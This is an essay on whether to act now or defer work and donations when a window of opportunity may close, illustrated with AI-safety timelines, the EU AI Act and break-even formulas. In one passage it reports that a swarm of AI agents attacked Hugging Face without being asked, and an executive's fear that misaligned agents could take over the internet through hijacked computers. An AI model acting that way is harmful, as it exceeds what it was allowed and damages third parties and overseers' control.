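# Acting now or deferring to later when a window of opportunity may close

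## The three options and what a closing window is

Anyone trying to reduce a large risk has to decide what to act on and when. Donors often call the question of timing "giving now or giving later", but it applies to working time as much as to money. The answer depends partly on whether the chance to make a difference will still exist later.

An engineer with some savings worries that advanced AI could do irreversible damage. She could fund safety research or do some herself this year. She could spend three years learning the field or building an organisation that employs safety researchers. Or she could put her savings in a fund for later generations to spend on AI safety or on whatever looks most dangerous by then.

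People are taking all three options. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, fund research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity, according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). For people who would rather build an organisation, the large grant-maker Coefficient Giving has a call for founders of AI safety groups, offering up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build at scale, as the blogger Scott Alexander relayed in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, which holds about $3.2 million, takes the third option. Its managers plan to wait for exceptional opportunities that may be "years, decades, or even centuries ahead". To stay in practice, they make one small grant a year, worth less than 1% of the fund. In September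 2025 they gave $5,393 to METR, a research group that measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing.

### Direct work, near-term investment and punting

Direct work is work or spending aimed at the problem itself. Near-term investment means building resources (skills, staff, savings, contacts) to use on the problem within a few years. Punting to the future means leaving the work to later people, or to one's later self, while trying to give them more money, skill, knowledge or allies.

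"Direct work" has another common use, as Michael Aird points out in his 2020 survey for Convergence Analysis, *Crucial questions about optimal timing of work and donations*. Career advisers often use it for a job that does good in itself, as opposed to a well-paid job that someone takes in order to donate. In the sense that matters for timing, an engineer who donates to this year's safety research is doing direct work, even if she takes no part in the research herself.

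Near-term investment differs from punting in when the resources are put to use. Aird divides the options a little differently. A donor can give now, invest and give later in life, or endow a foundation that spends the money after the donor's death. His middle option for a worker includes gaining skills to reduce AI risks decades from now, which would count as punting to a later self if the options were divided by date. The date matters more than the label, because a deadline ten years away leaves time for a three-year training plan but not a thirty-year one. People can also combine the options. A donor can spend any fraction of her money in any year, and "later" can mean anything from months to millennia.

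The phrase "punting to the future" comes from the essayist Brian Tomasik, who used it in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013) to mean leaving the hard questions to later generations who will be better equipped to answer them. He thought people had basically no other choice, since discoveries in physics, neuroscience and ethics would probably transform their views of what to do. He gives the example of an altruist in 1800 who tries to bet on the specific issue that will matter most centuries later. That person would almost certainly have bet wrong, but might well have guessed that world peace, philosophical reflection and institutions for compromise were worth promoting. So punting in Tomasik's sense mostly means leaving behind a wiser society, and saving money is only one way to do it. The main danger he saw was that later people, though probably intelligent enough, may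 not care about the same things. A change in the aims of whoever ends up controlling the resources is usually called value drift, and it can affect a person's own later self as well as her heirs.

### Influence at a given time

To compare acting now with acting later, one needs a measure of how much a given sum can do at each date. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed one in a 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* He defined one time as more influential than another if and only if you would prefer to give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist altruist living at the first time rather than the second, provided she must spend it on direct work and cannot invest it. A longtermist altruist is someone who is trying to do good and cares above all about how the very long-run future goes.

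Without the condition at the end, earlier times would have a built-in advantage whenever investments reliably grow, because an earlier person could always invest the gift and pass on a larger one. The later book chapter *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) expresses the same idea as the expected good one can do by directly spending a unit of resources at a given time. "Investment" there includes recruiting more altruists as well as buying shares.

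Under this definition, influence depends on both how pivotal the moment is and whether the people alive understand enough to do anything about it. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the course of human history, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time without being influential. MacAskill also treats influence as relative to the person. A farmer in the Central African Republic may have no access to the opportunities that make the present important for a rich donor, so that importance does not determine what she should do.

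MacAskill compares the options with an example that ignores investment growth. Suppose the best thing you can do with your money today is worth 1 unit of good. A future person has a 50% chance of a best option worth 2 units and a 50% chance of one worth only 0.5. Her expected result is 1.25, so you should pass the money on. If her chance of the better option is only 10%, the expected result falls to 0.65 and you should spend the money yourself. In this calculation, a closing window raises the probability that the future person finds only poor options, or none. MacAskill concludes that the present is probably not the most influential time.

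### What it means for a window to close

A window of opportunity is the period in which work on a problem can still make a difference, or can do so much more easily than later. The window for preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone closes completely once it happens. Other windows only narrow. A government can amend a law after passing it, but advocates usually find it harder to change the law then than while it is being drafted. Aird notes that people are always making decisions about which jobs to take, how to design systems and which policies to adopt, and each decision closes a small window for influencing it.

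Windows also open. In Aird's example, a determined group in 2020 had a far better chance of influencing how people will use quantum computers than any group in the sixteenth century. The window for influencing how nations govern outer space may still be mostly shut, if influencing it becomes easier once people are closer to settling there.

Claims about windows in AI often include specific dates. After the 2026 elections to the US Congress, Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, called the new Congress's term a "crucial window" in AI's development and suggested that its two years may be the most important there will ever be for AI. If he is right, a campaign for AI legislation that is ready in five years will be too late to influence that Congress. But the importance of a period isn't enough to show that a window is closing. Someone who believes that the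 present offers unusual influence, and that it will go on doing so for centuries, has little reason to hurry.

### How the window bears on the choice

Aird's survey contains the claim on which most of the later argument about timing builds. Suppose that a window for working on some problem is open now. The likelier it is to close, and the sooner it is likely to close, the stronger the case for:

1. doing or supporting direct work on the problem;
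2. if one defers at all, deferring to the relatively near future, for example by investing or recruiting in ways that pay off in a few years rather than many decades;
3. working on this problem ahead of problems whose windows are less likely to close, or likely to close later.

The second item is what near-term investment means here. The claim therefore allows some delay, since a person can take a deadline seriously and still spend the next two years in training. The third is about which problem to work on. One of Aird's examples is to put risks that could strike in the next few years ahead of risks that look larger but are probably five or more years away. Another, within AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), is to favour approaches that would work even if transformative AI arrives soon. One reason he reports is that a problem with an early deadline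 may receive less work in total before time runs out. If extra work on a problem does less good as more is done, an extra hour will do more good on the problem that receives less work.

How likely and how soon are separate quantities, and they can pull apart. Imagine one window that is 90% likely to close, but not for sixty years, and another that has a 30% chance of closing within two. The engineer's three years of training are safe from the first deadline. The second window will probably stay open, yet in the three cases out of ten where it shuts, she finishes too late. (The figures are only for illustration.)

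For windows that have not opened yet, the claim is reversed. The more likely the window is still shut, and the longer it will probably stay shut, the stronger the case for punting rather than direct work, for punting further ahead than otherwise, and for working now on other problems whose windows are already open or will open sooner.

Aird says this holds only if everything else stays the same. He imagines Alice, who thinks $1,000 would do more good in ten years than today but gives it now because she is worried about value drift. Bob thinks influence is falling but still waits, because he expects ten years of investment growth to more than make up for the fall. Both choices are consistent with the claim, which covers the direction in which a closing window should shift a decision, but not how much the window matters compared with growth, learning or drift. In a footnote, Aird makes an exception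 for deadlines so short that work has almost no chance of producing results in time.

### Where the boundary blurs

A commenter on MacAskill's 2019 post argued that preventing human extinction, which looks like the clearest case of direct work, does not naturally belong in that category when the question is whether to punt. If people survive, later generations can still decide what matters and what to do about it, and punting is supposed to leave those decisions to them. On this view preventing extinction is the greatest punt of all, so a comparison between "reduce extinction risk" and "leave it to the future" is between two forms of punting.

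One reply in that discussion was to look at how the benefit arrives. Saving money for a more influential century helps mainly through what people in that century do with it, whereas preventing extinction helps every later generation by letting it exist, whether or not it lives at an influential time. This distinction is usable, but it makes punting a narrower category than MacAskill may have had in mind, and it is unclear how many real activities fit.

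Another commenter thought there might be no single scale from direct to deferred. Reducing extinction risk today leaves open which problems later people should care about most, but it requires choosing a method now. Training people to reduce extinction risk in future settles which problem to work on and lets them choose the method. Each approach therefore defers a decision that the other makes now. For timing, the deadline is usually what matters. Work to stop a particular catastrophe has to take effect before the catastrophe, however much freedom it leaves to people afterwards, so it makes sense to keep calling it direct.

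Direct work can also build resources, which further blurs the boundary between the two. Research on a specific problem in AI alignment may attract funding and talent, give the field some academic credibility, and leave results for later researchers to build on. Tomasik made the similar point that people who study a concrete question may draw others in by example more effectively than people who only preach that such questions are important. But Aird warns that outsiders may see some early work as pointless or premature, which could make money and recruits harder to find.

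Careers mix the two in the same way. Aird thinks 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises on careers with social impact, has strong arguments that the best jobs for building relevant skills are often jobs that already do good directly. Our engineer might learn more in three years at a safety research group than in three years of preparing to join one, and the group would have her research as well. Recruiting can be either investment or direct work. The economist Philip Trammell, whom Aird quotes, counts it as investment only if the recruits go on to give or invest in their turn. If they all spend everything on the cause the following year, the recruiter has produced a burst of direct work, delayed by a year.

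## How to tell whether a window is closing, and when

Nobody can say how likely a window is to close without knowing what would close it. Four questions help, and it is best to answer them before looking at any forecast:

1. Is the window open yet?
2. What event would close it?
3. Would that event end all influence, or only raise its price?
4. Can anyone postpone the event?

### Is the window open yet?

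Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks the window for usefully slowing AI down opened only recently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense then because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or manipulation. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, he says, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

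Amodei has an interest in the matter, since a slowdown in 2023 would have held back his own company. His argument also covers only research on the models themselves. People could have used 2023 to draft laws or train inspectors regardless of how capable the models were. A window can be shut for one kind of work on a problem and open for another, so it helps to ask about the specific work one has in mind.

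### What event would close it?

A window has most clearly closed when nobody can undo the loss. Amodei mentions in the same essay that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. That research came too late for his father but could still help later patients, whereas human extinction would close the window for everyone at once.

A decision can also close a window. Anthropic planned to start pretraining its next model in November 2026, then moved the start to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large amount of data. Proposals for how the company should prepare that run, or guard the resulting model against theft, are easier to act on before the run starts, because acting on them later might mean interrupting or repeating it.

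Legislators close a window when they finish writing a law, though as the European case below shows, they don't always close it firmly.

Other people can close a window by doing the work first. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' capabilities to safety, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 further employees. An extra hour of work by an outside researcher with the same skills may now add less than it did a year ago. This fall in the value of extra work as others join in is called crowding, and it applies to money too. According to Aird's survey for Convergence Analysis, more funders could enter a field because of growing concern for future generations, a smaller disaster that serves as a warning, or large funds starting to spend what they have saved. Crowding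 can also reverse if the movement behind a cause collapses, because the work becomes neglected again and an extra dollar achieves more.

Some windows narrow gradually, with no single event that closes them. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Aird quotes, points out that if people are heading steadily in the wrong direction, changing course does more good the earlier they do it. He imagines effective altruists training specialists to fight one particular risk when they should have been training generalists. Each year adds more people with the wrong training, but there is no date on which it becomes too late to switch. For a window like this, it makes more sense to estimate how much is lost with each year of delay than to look for a deadline.

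### Hard and soft closings

A closing is hard if it ends all influence and soft if it only makes influence more expensive. The share of a resource's usefulness that survives the closing is its residual value. After extinction the residual value of money set aside to prevent it is zero. If changing a rule costs five times as much once it is law, a dollar saved for the purpose keeps a residual value of about a fifth. (The figure is only for illustration.)

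People often talk about AI law as if the window for shaping it could hardly be reopened once it closed. Aird quotes Nicolas Moës, who follows European AI policy, as saying that laws are very difficult to change once written, and that the first AI law would probably "shape the box in which future legislation can evolve". Moës concluded that people concerned about AGI already needed to be present. He said this before the European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act, so the Act's later history is a fair test of his claim.

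Air Street Press' *Is the EU AI Act actually useful* reports that the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and that it became law in August 2024. The text was quite open to change in between. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* recounts that the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 prompted legislators to bring general-purpose AI into the Act, considerably widening its scope. Once the Act had passed, Parliament became protective of it. In June 2025 McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, wrote in *US pressure has complicated efforts to regulate AI* that Parliament was "naturally inclined to defend" a package it had passed so recently after a hard-fought compromise. He also noted that the political mood had turned towards deregulation.

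The EU did delay some of the AI Act's deadlines. It did so through a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which had been proposed by November 2025, when Technology's Legal Edge's *Digital autofocus* (2025) reviewed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the final text was in force by the end of July 2026. The main change concerns "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the original Act, new duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2027 for systems covered by product-safety law. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, and says that businesses had worried about the August 2026 date because too few technical standards and guidelines were ready.

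Within two years of passing the Act, and about eight months after the proposal, the EU had postponed some of its most demanding duties by 12 to 16 months. Writing the Act had taken more than three years. The amendments left most of the Act in place, so the delay is weaker evidence against Moës's claim than it looks. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), a critic who thinks the Act overregulates complained that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels had only bought itself time. According to ComplexDiscovery, the amendments also kept the general application date of 2 August 2026 and the AI Office's full enforcement role from that date. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* suggests why the structure would last. The EU's central institutions have a budget of only about 1% of the bloc's income and no direct power to tax, so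 they make their mark by legislating and have little incentive to repeal their laws.

Moës was right that the Act's basic structure was fixed, but too pessimistic about how much could still change within it. Legislators changed dates and added rules. At Parliament's urging, after a run of scandals, they even tightened the Act in one respect by banning "nudifier" apps and AI-made child sexual abuse material. A campaigner who arrived in 2025 still had a chance of winning a new prohibition, but was probably too late to get the high-risk category abolished.

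This example covers one law over two years, and the pressure to amend it came from governments and industry. The same change would have been far harder for a small charity, and perhaps impossible. Residual value therefore depends on who holds the resource and what they want to change.

Reopening the law also harmed people who hadn't asked for changes. In December 2025 companies were freezing their preparations, because the rules might change and nobody knew whether the amendments would pass before the August 2026 deadline. Cooley's *‘Pure Regulatory Chaos’* (2025) quotes a warning from Patrick Van Eecke, a partner at the law firm, that compliance work done then could be wasted. Aird argues that, at the early stage, the more lasting a decision is, the more harm someone can do by influencing it badly, for instance by locking in a poor rule. A closing window is therefore a reason to act sooner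 only if one has something worth locking in.

### From a forecast to a closing probability

The usual starting point for windows that depend on AI progress is a forecast of some AI milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, updated its forecasts in August 2026. Its nearest milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group calls this later milestone "AGI" when it charts its own past views.

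The reasoning behind the dates can be checked by hand. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that AI currently makes software engineers at AI companies about twice as fast. He thinks the gain over unaided work (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of about 20 times. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

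The result depends heavily on the starting figure, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Using that figure and keeping his other numbers the same gives spring 2030. The group's full model combines this method with two others, one based on the length of coding tasks AI can complete and one based on AI companies' revenue. All three give similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, although the same people chose the inputs for all of them.

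The most useful figures for a decision about timing come from Kokotajlo's colleague Brendan Halstead. Using the model, he got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

Two points on a cumulative probability curve are enough to calculate the chance that a window still open at the first date will close by the second. Suppose a window closes when an Automated Coder arrives. Halstead's forecast then implies a 60% chance that it closes by January 2030 and an 80% chance that it closes by January 2035. If it is still open in January 2030, the chance that it closes in the next five years is the 20-point difference divided by the remaining 40 points, or 50%.

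The yearly rate, usually written *h*, is the constant chance of closing each year that would produce the same total. A 60% chance of closing over the 41 months from August 2026 to January 2030 works out to about 24% a year. For the five years after that, the rate is about 13% a year. Someone who used only the 80% figure and spread it evenly from 2026 to 2035 would get about 17% a year, which is too low for the years in which she has to decide and too high for the later ones.

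The rate falls because the forecast has a long tail. If an Automated Coder hasn't arrived by 2030, something has probably gone more slowly than the forecasters expected, and it may stay slow. The AI Futures Project told a reader of an earlier forecast that a year of apparently slower progress could leave its forecasters less certain than before, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

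### Why an AGI date is not a closing date

Few windows close exactly when an AI milestone arrives. Suppose that the engineer from the earlier example plans to write software for safety experiments. An Automated Coder might make her skills redundant, or it might leave her with more to do, because somebody has to decide which experiments are worth running. Say she gives each possibility an even chance. She also thinks that if AI doesn't shut her out, there is a 10% chance that enough other people will enter the field by 2030 to make her contribution negligible. Using Halstead's forecast, the calculation for January 2030 is:

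- chance that an Automated Coder arrives and closes her window: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30;
- chance that it does not, but crowding closes the window: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07;
- total closing probability: 0.37.

Her window is 37% likely to close by then, well below the 60% she would get by treating the milestone as a deadline. The 50% and 10% are invented and she could dispute both, but they at least concern her own window. She should also allow for lead time, the delay between starting work and its taking effect. If her software would take a year to become useful, the date that matters to her is January 2029.

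People can also expect a window to close later than it will. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He was extrapolating from an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. His scenario doesn't require an AI that can replace every software engineer, so anyone working to prevent that kind of damage would be planning for too late a date if she waited for AGI.

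Two forecasters can also disagree in opposite directions about different milestones. In the forum discussion of *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one commenter first placed himself between Kokotajlo's views and those of another member of the group, Eli Lifland. After checking his own numbers, he found that he expected an Automated Coder somewhat sooner than Lifland did and Top-Expert-Dominating AI somewhat later. He added that his views weren't very stable. A donor who asked him and Lifland for "the AGI date" would learn little about where they disagreed.

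Many windows have nothing to do with AI capability. The EU's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin in December 2027 whether or not an Automated Coder exists by then, and that date is the deadline for anyone hoping to influence the missing technical standards. AI progress can also open windows. Amodei, for example, thinks it has made 2026 a better time to study alignment than 2023. A forecast of AGI also doesn't settle the date by which a donor should have spent her money.

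### Can anyone postpone the event?

In the second half of 2026, the companies building the most advanced AI began trying to slow its development, or said they were. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it planned to release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at that point, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

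Amodei's September essay made broader proposals. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access, but it can't carry out the other proposals alone. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) notes that American companies might need waivers from antitrust law before they could coordinate. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and also promised to admit evaluators. Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security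 work.

Amodei went further on 30 November, announcing in a second essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and protect it against theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants Congress to pass a law that includes speed limits on AI systems building their successors.

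OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours later. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes two of them. One would limit how much more intelligent than people AI may become, though the limits could loosen over time. The other would set a series of capability thresholds that developers could pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. OpenAI also said that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost".

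All this has probably gained very little time so far. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He offers this to show that six weeks is a real sacrifice, but it is also a reason to expect that a delay at one company will do little to change when somebody first reaches a milestone, since a close rival can take the lead. Anthropic is also continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, which UA.News says will make up some of the lost time, though by no means all of it.

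Some critics doubt that the delay deserves the attention it got. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the company released new models on schedule throughout. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes most of the proposed law but doubts that it would force companies to comply. He says that even the promise to evaluators has not been fully kept, since companies have trade secrets to protect and full employee-like access is expensive and annoying.

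A binding law could move the deadline by more than any of these voluntary pauses. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Because that would also apply to rivals, it would remove the main weakness of a delay at one company. It would not cover companies in China unless their government agreed to something similar.

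### What a possible delay does to the estimate

The AI Futures Project's dates don't account for government action to slow AI. Its forecasters used to be unclear about whether their forecasts allowed for such action, and some assumed there would be none. In August 2026 they settled on forecasting what happens if AI goes "as fast as is technically feasible", so anyone who expects a slowdown has to adjust the dates for it.

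If every route to the milestone took a year longer, the chance of reaching it by January 2030 would be whatever the original forecast gave for January 2029. With Halstead's 60% and the constant yearly rate worked out above, the results are roughly these:

| Delay to the milestone | Chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Six weeks | 59% |
| One year | 48% |
| Two years | 32% |

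The constant rate is a simplification, so the last two figures could easily be off by several points. Even so, the table shows a large gap between the November announcement and the September ambition. A six-week delay would change almost nothing for a donor, even if the whole industry matched it, while the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for would matter a great deal.

Nobody knows whether such a delay will happen, so it should enter the estimate as a probability too. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a one-year delay, and otherwise none, should lower the 60% to 57%. She should also check which windows the delay would move. Slower progress at the frontier gives alignment researchers more time, but it doesn't lengthen the new Congress's term or postpone the EU's dates again.

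Campaigning for a delay is also direct work, and the window for it closes before the window it is meant to extend. For example, a law that takes two years to pass cannot delay a model that a company finishes training next year.

### Signs of a bad estimate

A single date is the easiest warning sign to spot. *AI 2027* has a year in its title. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing, and that they wanted a concrete story even though any particular detailed story is unlikely. A casual reader could still take the year for a prediction, but a median leaves half of the probability on later dates. A median can also change. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. A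 plan built around the earlier forecast would have lost more than a year in that time.

We should also worry when someone estimates the date of a milestone without saying what becomes impossible, or harder, once it arrives. "AGI by 2030, so we must act now" has this gap. There may well be an answer, but the person making the claim has to supply it, and it will be different for a lobbyist and a programmer.

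The last sign is that nothing could change the estimate. MacAskill, in a passage that Aird quotes, gives three reasons for caution about believing that one's own time is unusually important: present events are easier to see than distant ones, people who want more action on a risk may unconsciously overstate it, and earlier generations raised alarms about the bicycle and the train. He doesn't think these reasons refute anyone's argument. One safeguard is to write down in advance what one expects to see, as the AI Futures Project did in an old scenario that it now grades against events. By August 2026 it judged that AI was advancing at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and it conceded that a predicted centralisation of China's AI projects had not happened. Our engineer could write down on one sheet of paper the event that would close her window, her estimate of the chance that it happens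 by 2030, and the news that would make her halve or double that estimate.

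## How likely closure must be before acting now beats waiting

Our engineer estimated a 37% chance that her window will close by January 2030. Whether that is high enough to justify acting now depends on how much she would gain by waiting.

### The break-even probability

Suppose she has savings that would do 1 unit of good if she spent them on the problem today. If she waits and the window is still open, they will do G units. G, the growth factor, covers everything that could make the same savings more or less useful in the meantime. If the window has closed, they will do nothing. With *p* as the chance that the window closes during the wait, waiting is worth (1 − *p*) × G on average. She should therefore wait only if

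(1 − *p*) × G > 1, which is the same as *p* < 1 − 1/G.

Someone whose money would do twice as much good later can accept up to a 50% chance that the window will close. If waiting would add only a tenth, a 9% chance is enough to cancel the gain. The threshold rises slowly as the gain from waiting grows, so waiting despite a 90% chance of closure makes sense only if the money would do at least ten times as much good later. If the money would do less good later (G below 1), she should act now even if the window can never close.

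### What goes into the growth factor

G has four parts, each of which can be written as a yearly rate:

- *g*, the return on investment after inflation;
- *l*, learning, or how much better people get at choosing what to spend on;
- *c*, crowding;
- *d*, value drift.

The first two raise G and the last two lower it. MacAskill's *When should an effective altruist donate?* uses a similar list. As Riley Harris summarises it, the main considerations are whether there are good chances to invest in the growth of a movement, how quickly others are funding the best opportunities, how much better donors will become at finding them, and how far donors' values will improve. The last consideration means that drift can favour waiting, since *d* is negative if the engineer expects her later self to have better aims.

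The donor should count in *l* only the learning that happens whatever she does, because scientists publish results and other funders try things out. The researcher Sjir Hoeijmakers, quoted in Aird's survey for Convergence Analysis, distinguishes this from learning that happens only because she pays for research or tries something herself. She gets that second kind by acting, so it is not a reason to wait, and she should count it in the value of acting now.

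It is also easy to count the same danger twice. *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate* lists three ways a donor's resources might become worthless: existential catastrophe, expropriation and value drift. Value drift could go into the closing probability if it is sudden and complete, but it belongs in *d* if it is gradual. Similarly, the engineer's 37% already includes a small chance that newcomers make her contribution negligible, so her *c* should cover only milder crowding.

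### From a threshold to a yearly rate

If all four rates are constant and compound continuously, G after *T* years is e^((*g* + *l* − *c* − *d*)*T*). A window with a constant closing rate *h* has a chance of e^(−*hT*) of staying open for that long. Multiplying the two gives the value of waiting, e^((*g* + *l* − *c* − *d* − *h*)*T*), which is greater than 1 only if

*g* + *l* > *c* + *d* + *h*.

The formula compounds continuously, so a yearly chance of closing has to be converted to a continuous rate first. A 24% yearly chance becomes a rate of about 27%. For small chances, the two figures are almost the same.

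Adding the closing rate to the other losses from delay treats it as a discount rate, an idea that economists developed for human lifetimes. A person who may die before she can enjoy her savings has a reason to spend them sooner. The classic treatment is Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965). *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality* (Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury, 2012) explains that Yaari's model adds the mortality rate to the rate at which the person already discounts the future.

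The same reasoning applies to risks other than death. In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), Dasgupta and Maskin imagine a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen while a flock of crows may arrive at any moment and eat them all. If the crows arrive at a constant rate *r* and the berries will be worth *V* at time *T*, the bird should value them today at e^(−*rT*)*V*. The same formula applies to a window of opportunity, with *r* as the window's closing rate.

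Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, find the same rule behind such problems in biology, economics and machine learning: it is best to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate, and to act when the two rates are equal. They also note that slower growth in the reward is indistinguishable from faster discounting. Crowding and drift can therefore appear on the same side of the condition as the closing rate, even though neither closes the window.

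*T* drops out of the condition. With constant rates, if waiting one year is worthwhile, so is waiting fifty, and there is never a reason to stop. There is a best date to act only if the rates change. Tannira and Bettencourt give the example of a reward that grows by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. Its percentage growth falls over time, and with a discount rate of 5% a year, the best time to collect it is year 20. Real learning probably slows down in a similar way, so assuming a constant *l* doesn't justify waiting for decades.

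### Can a donor insure against the closing?

Barro and Friedman (1977) found in *On Uncertain Lifetimes* that an uncertain lifetime gives people no reason to prefer spending now if they can buy life insurance and annuities at fair prices. A consumer can sign a contract that pays nothing if she dies but pays enough extra if she survives to exactly offset the risk of dying first.

A donor could in principle do the same by agreeing to give up her fund if the window closes, in return for a larger fund if it stays open. At a fair price the larger fund would be 1/(1 − *p*) times the original, so the closing probability would cancel out and she should wait whenever G is above 1. But the contract needs someone on the other side who wants money after the window has closed. Such a person could exist if the window closes because a law passes. Nobody could collect after human extinction, so nobody has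 a reason to offer the contract in that case.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, reach a related result for families. In their model, a parent's death need not make a family line discount the future, because children take the parent's place. Extinction ends every line at once, so for a family of constant size, the discount rate equals the yearly risk of extinction. They conclude that people who come to think extinction is more likely care less about anything that pays off later, and so have less incentive to invest in preventing it.

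This is compatible with the case for acting sooner, though the two may seem opposed. A high closing rate is a reason to spend money earlier, but most people could do that by spending it on themselves. The break-even condition applies to someone who has already decided which problem to spend the money on.

### A worked example

This example uses illustrative annual rates of 7% for investment return, 3% for learning, 2% for crowding and 1% for drift. Net growth is 7% a year (7 + 3 − 2 − 1), so after five years G is 1.42 and the threshold is about 30%. The table compares windows with different median closing times, assuming a constant closing rate.

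| Median time to closing | Closing rate *h* | Chance of closing within five years | Value of waiting five years (acting now = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 2.3% | 11% | 1.26 |
| 10 years | 6.9% | 29% | 1.00 |
| 5 years | 13.9% | 50% | 0.71 |
| 3 years | 23.1% | 69% | 0.45 |

If the median time to closure is ten years, the closing rate almost cancels the growth, so waiting makes almost no difference. For other cases, the break-even median in years is 69 divided by the net annual growth rate in per cent. With net growth of 3% a year, she should act now unless the median is more than 23 years away.

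The engineer's wait would run from August 2026 to January 2030. At 7% a year, G reaches 1.27 and the threshold is 21%. Her 37% chance of closure is well above that, so she should spend her savings on the problem now. To justify waiting, she would need net growth of about 13.5% a year, which is a lot to expect of an investment fund, though a beginner's skills might grow that fast.

The result depends at least as much on the growth figures as on the forecast of closure. If the engineer thinks she will probably lose interest in AI safety and sets *d* at 10%, net growth is −2% a year and she should act now whatever the forecast. A donor who expects to learn very fast could conclude from the same forecast that waiting is better. Two people may therefore agree about AI timelines and still disagree about whether to give now or later.

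### Windows that may never close, or only partly close

All four windows in the table close sooner or later. Suppose instead that a window has a 50% chance of never closing, and that if it does close, the median time to closure is still five years. The chance of closing within five years falls from 50% to 25%, and the value of waiting five years rises from 0.71 to 1.06, which makes waiting slightly better than acting now. A statement such as "if this window closes, it will probably be within five years" is therefore not enough to act on, because it leaves out how likely the window is to close at all.

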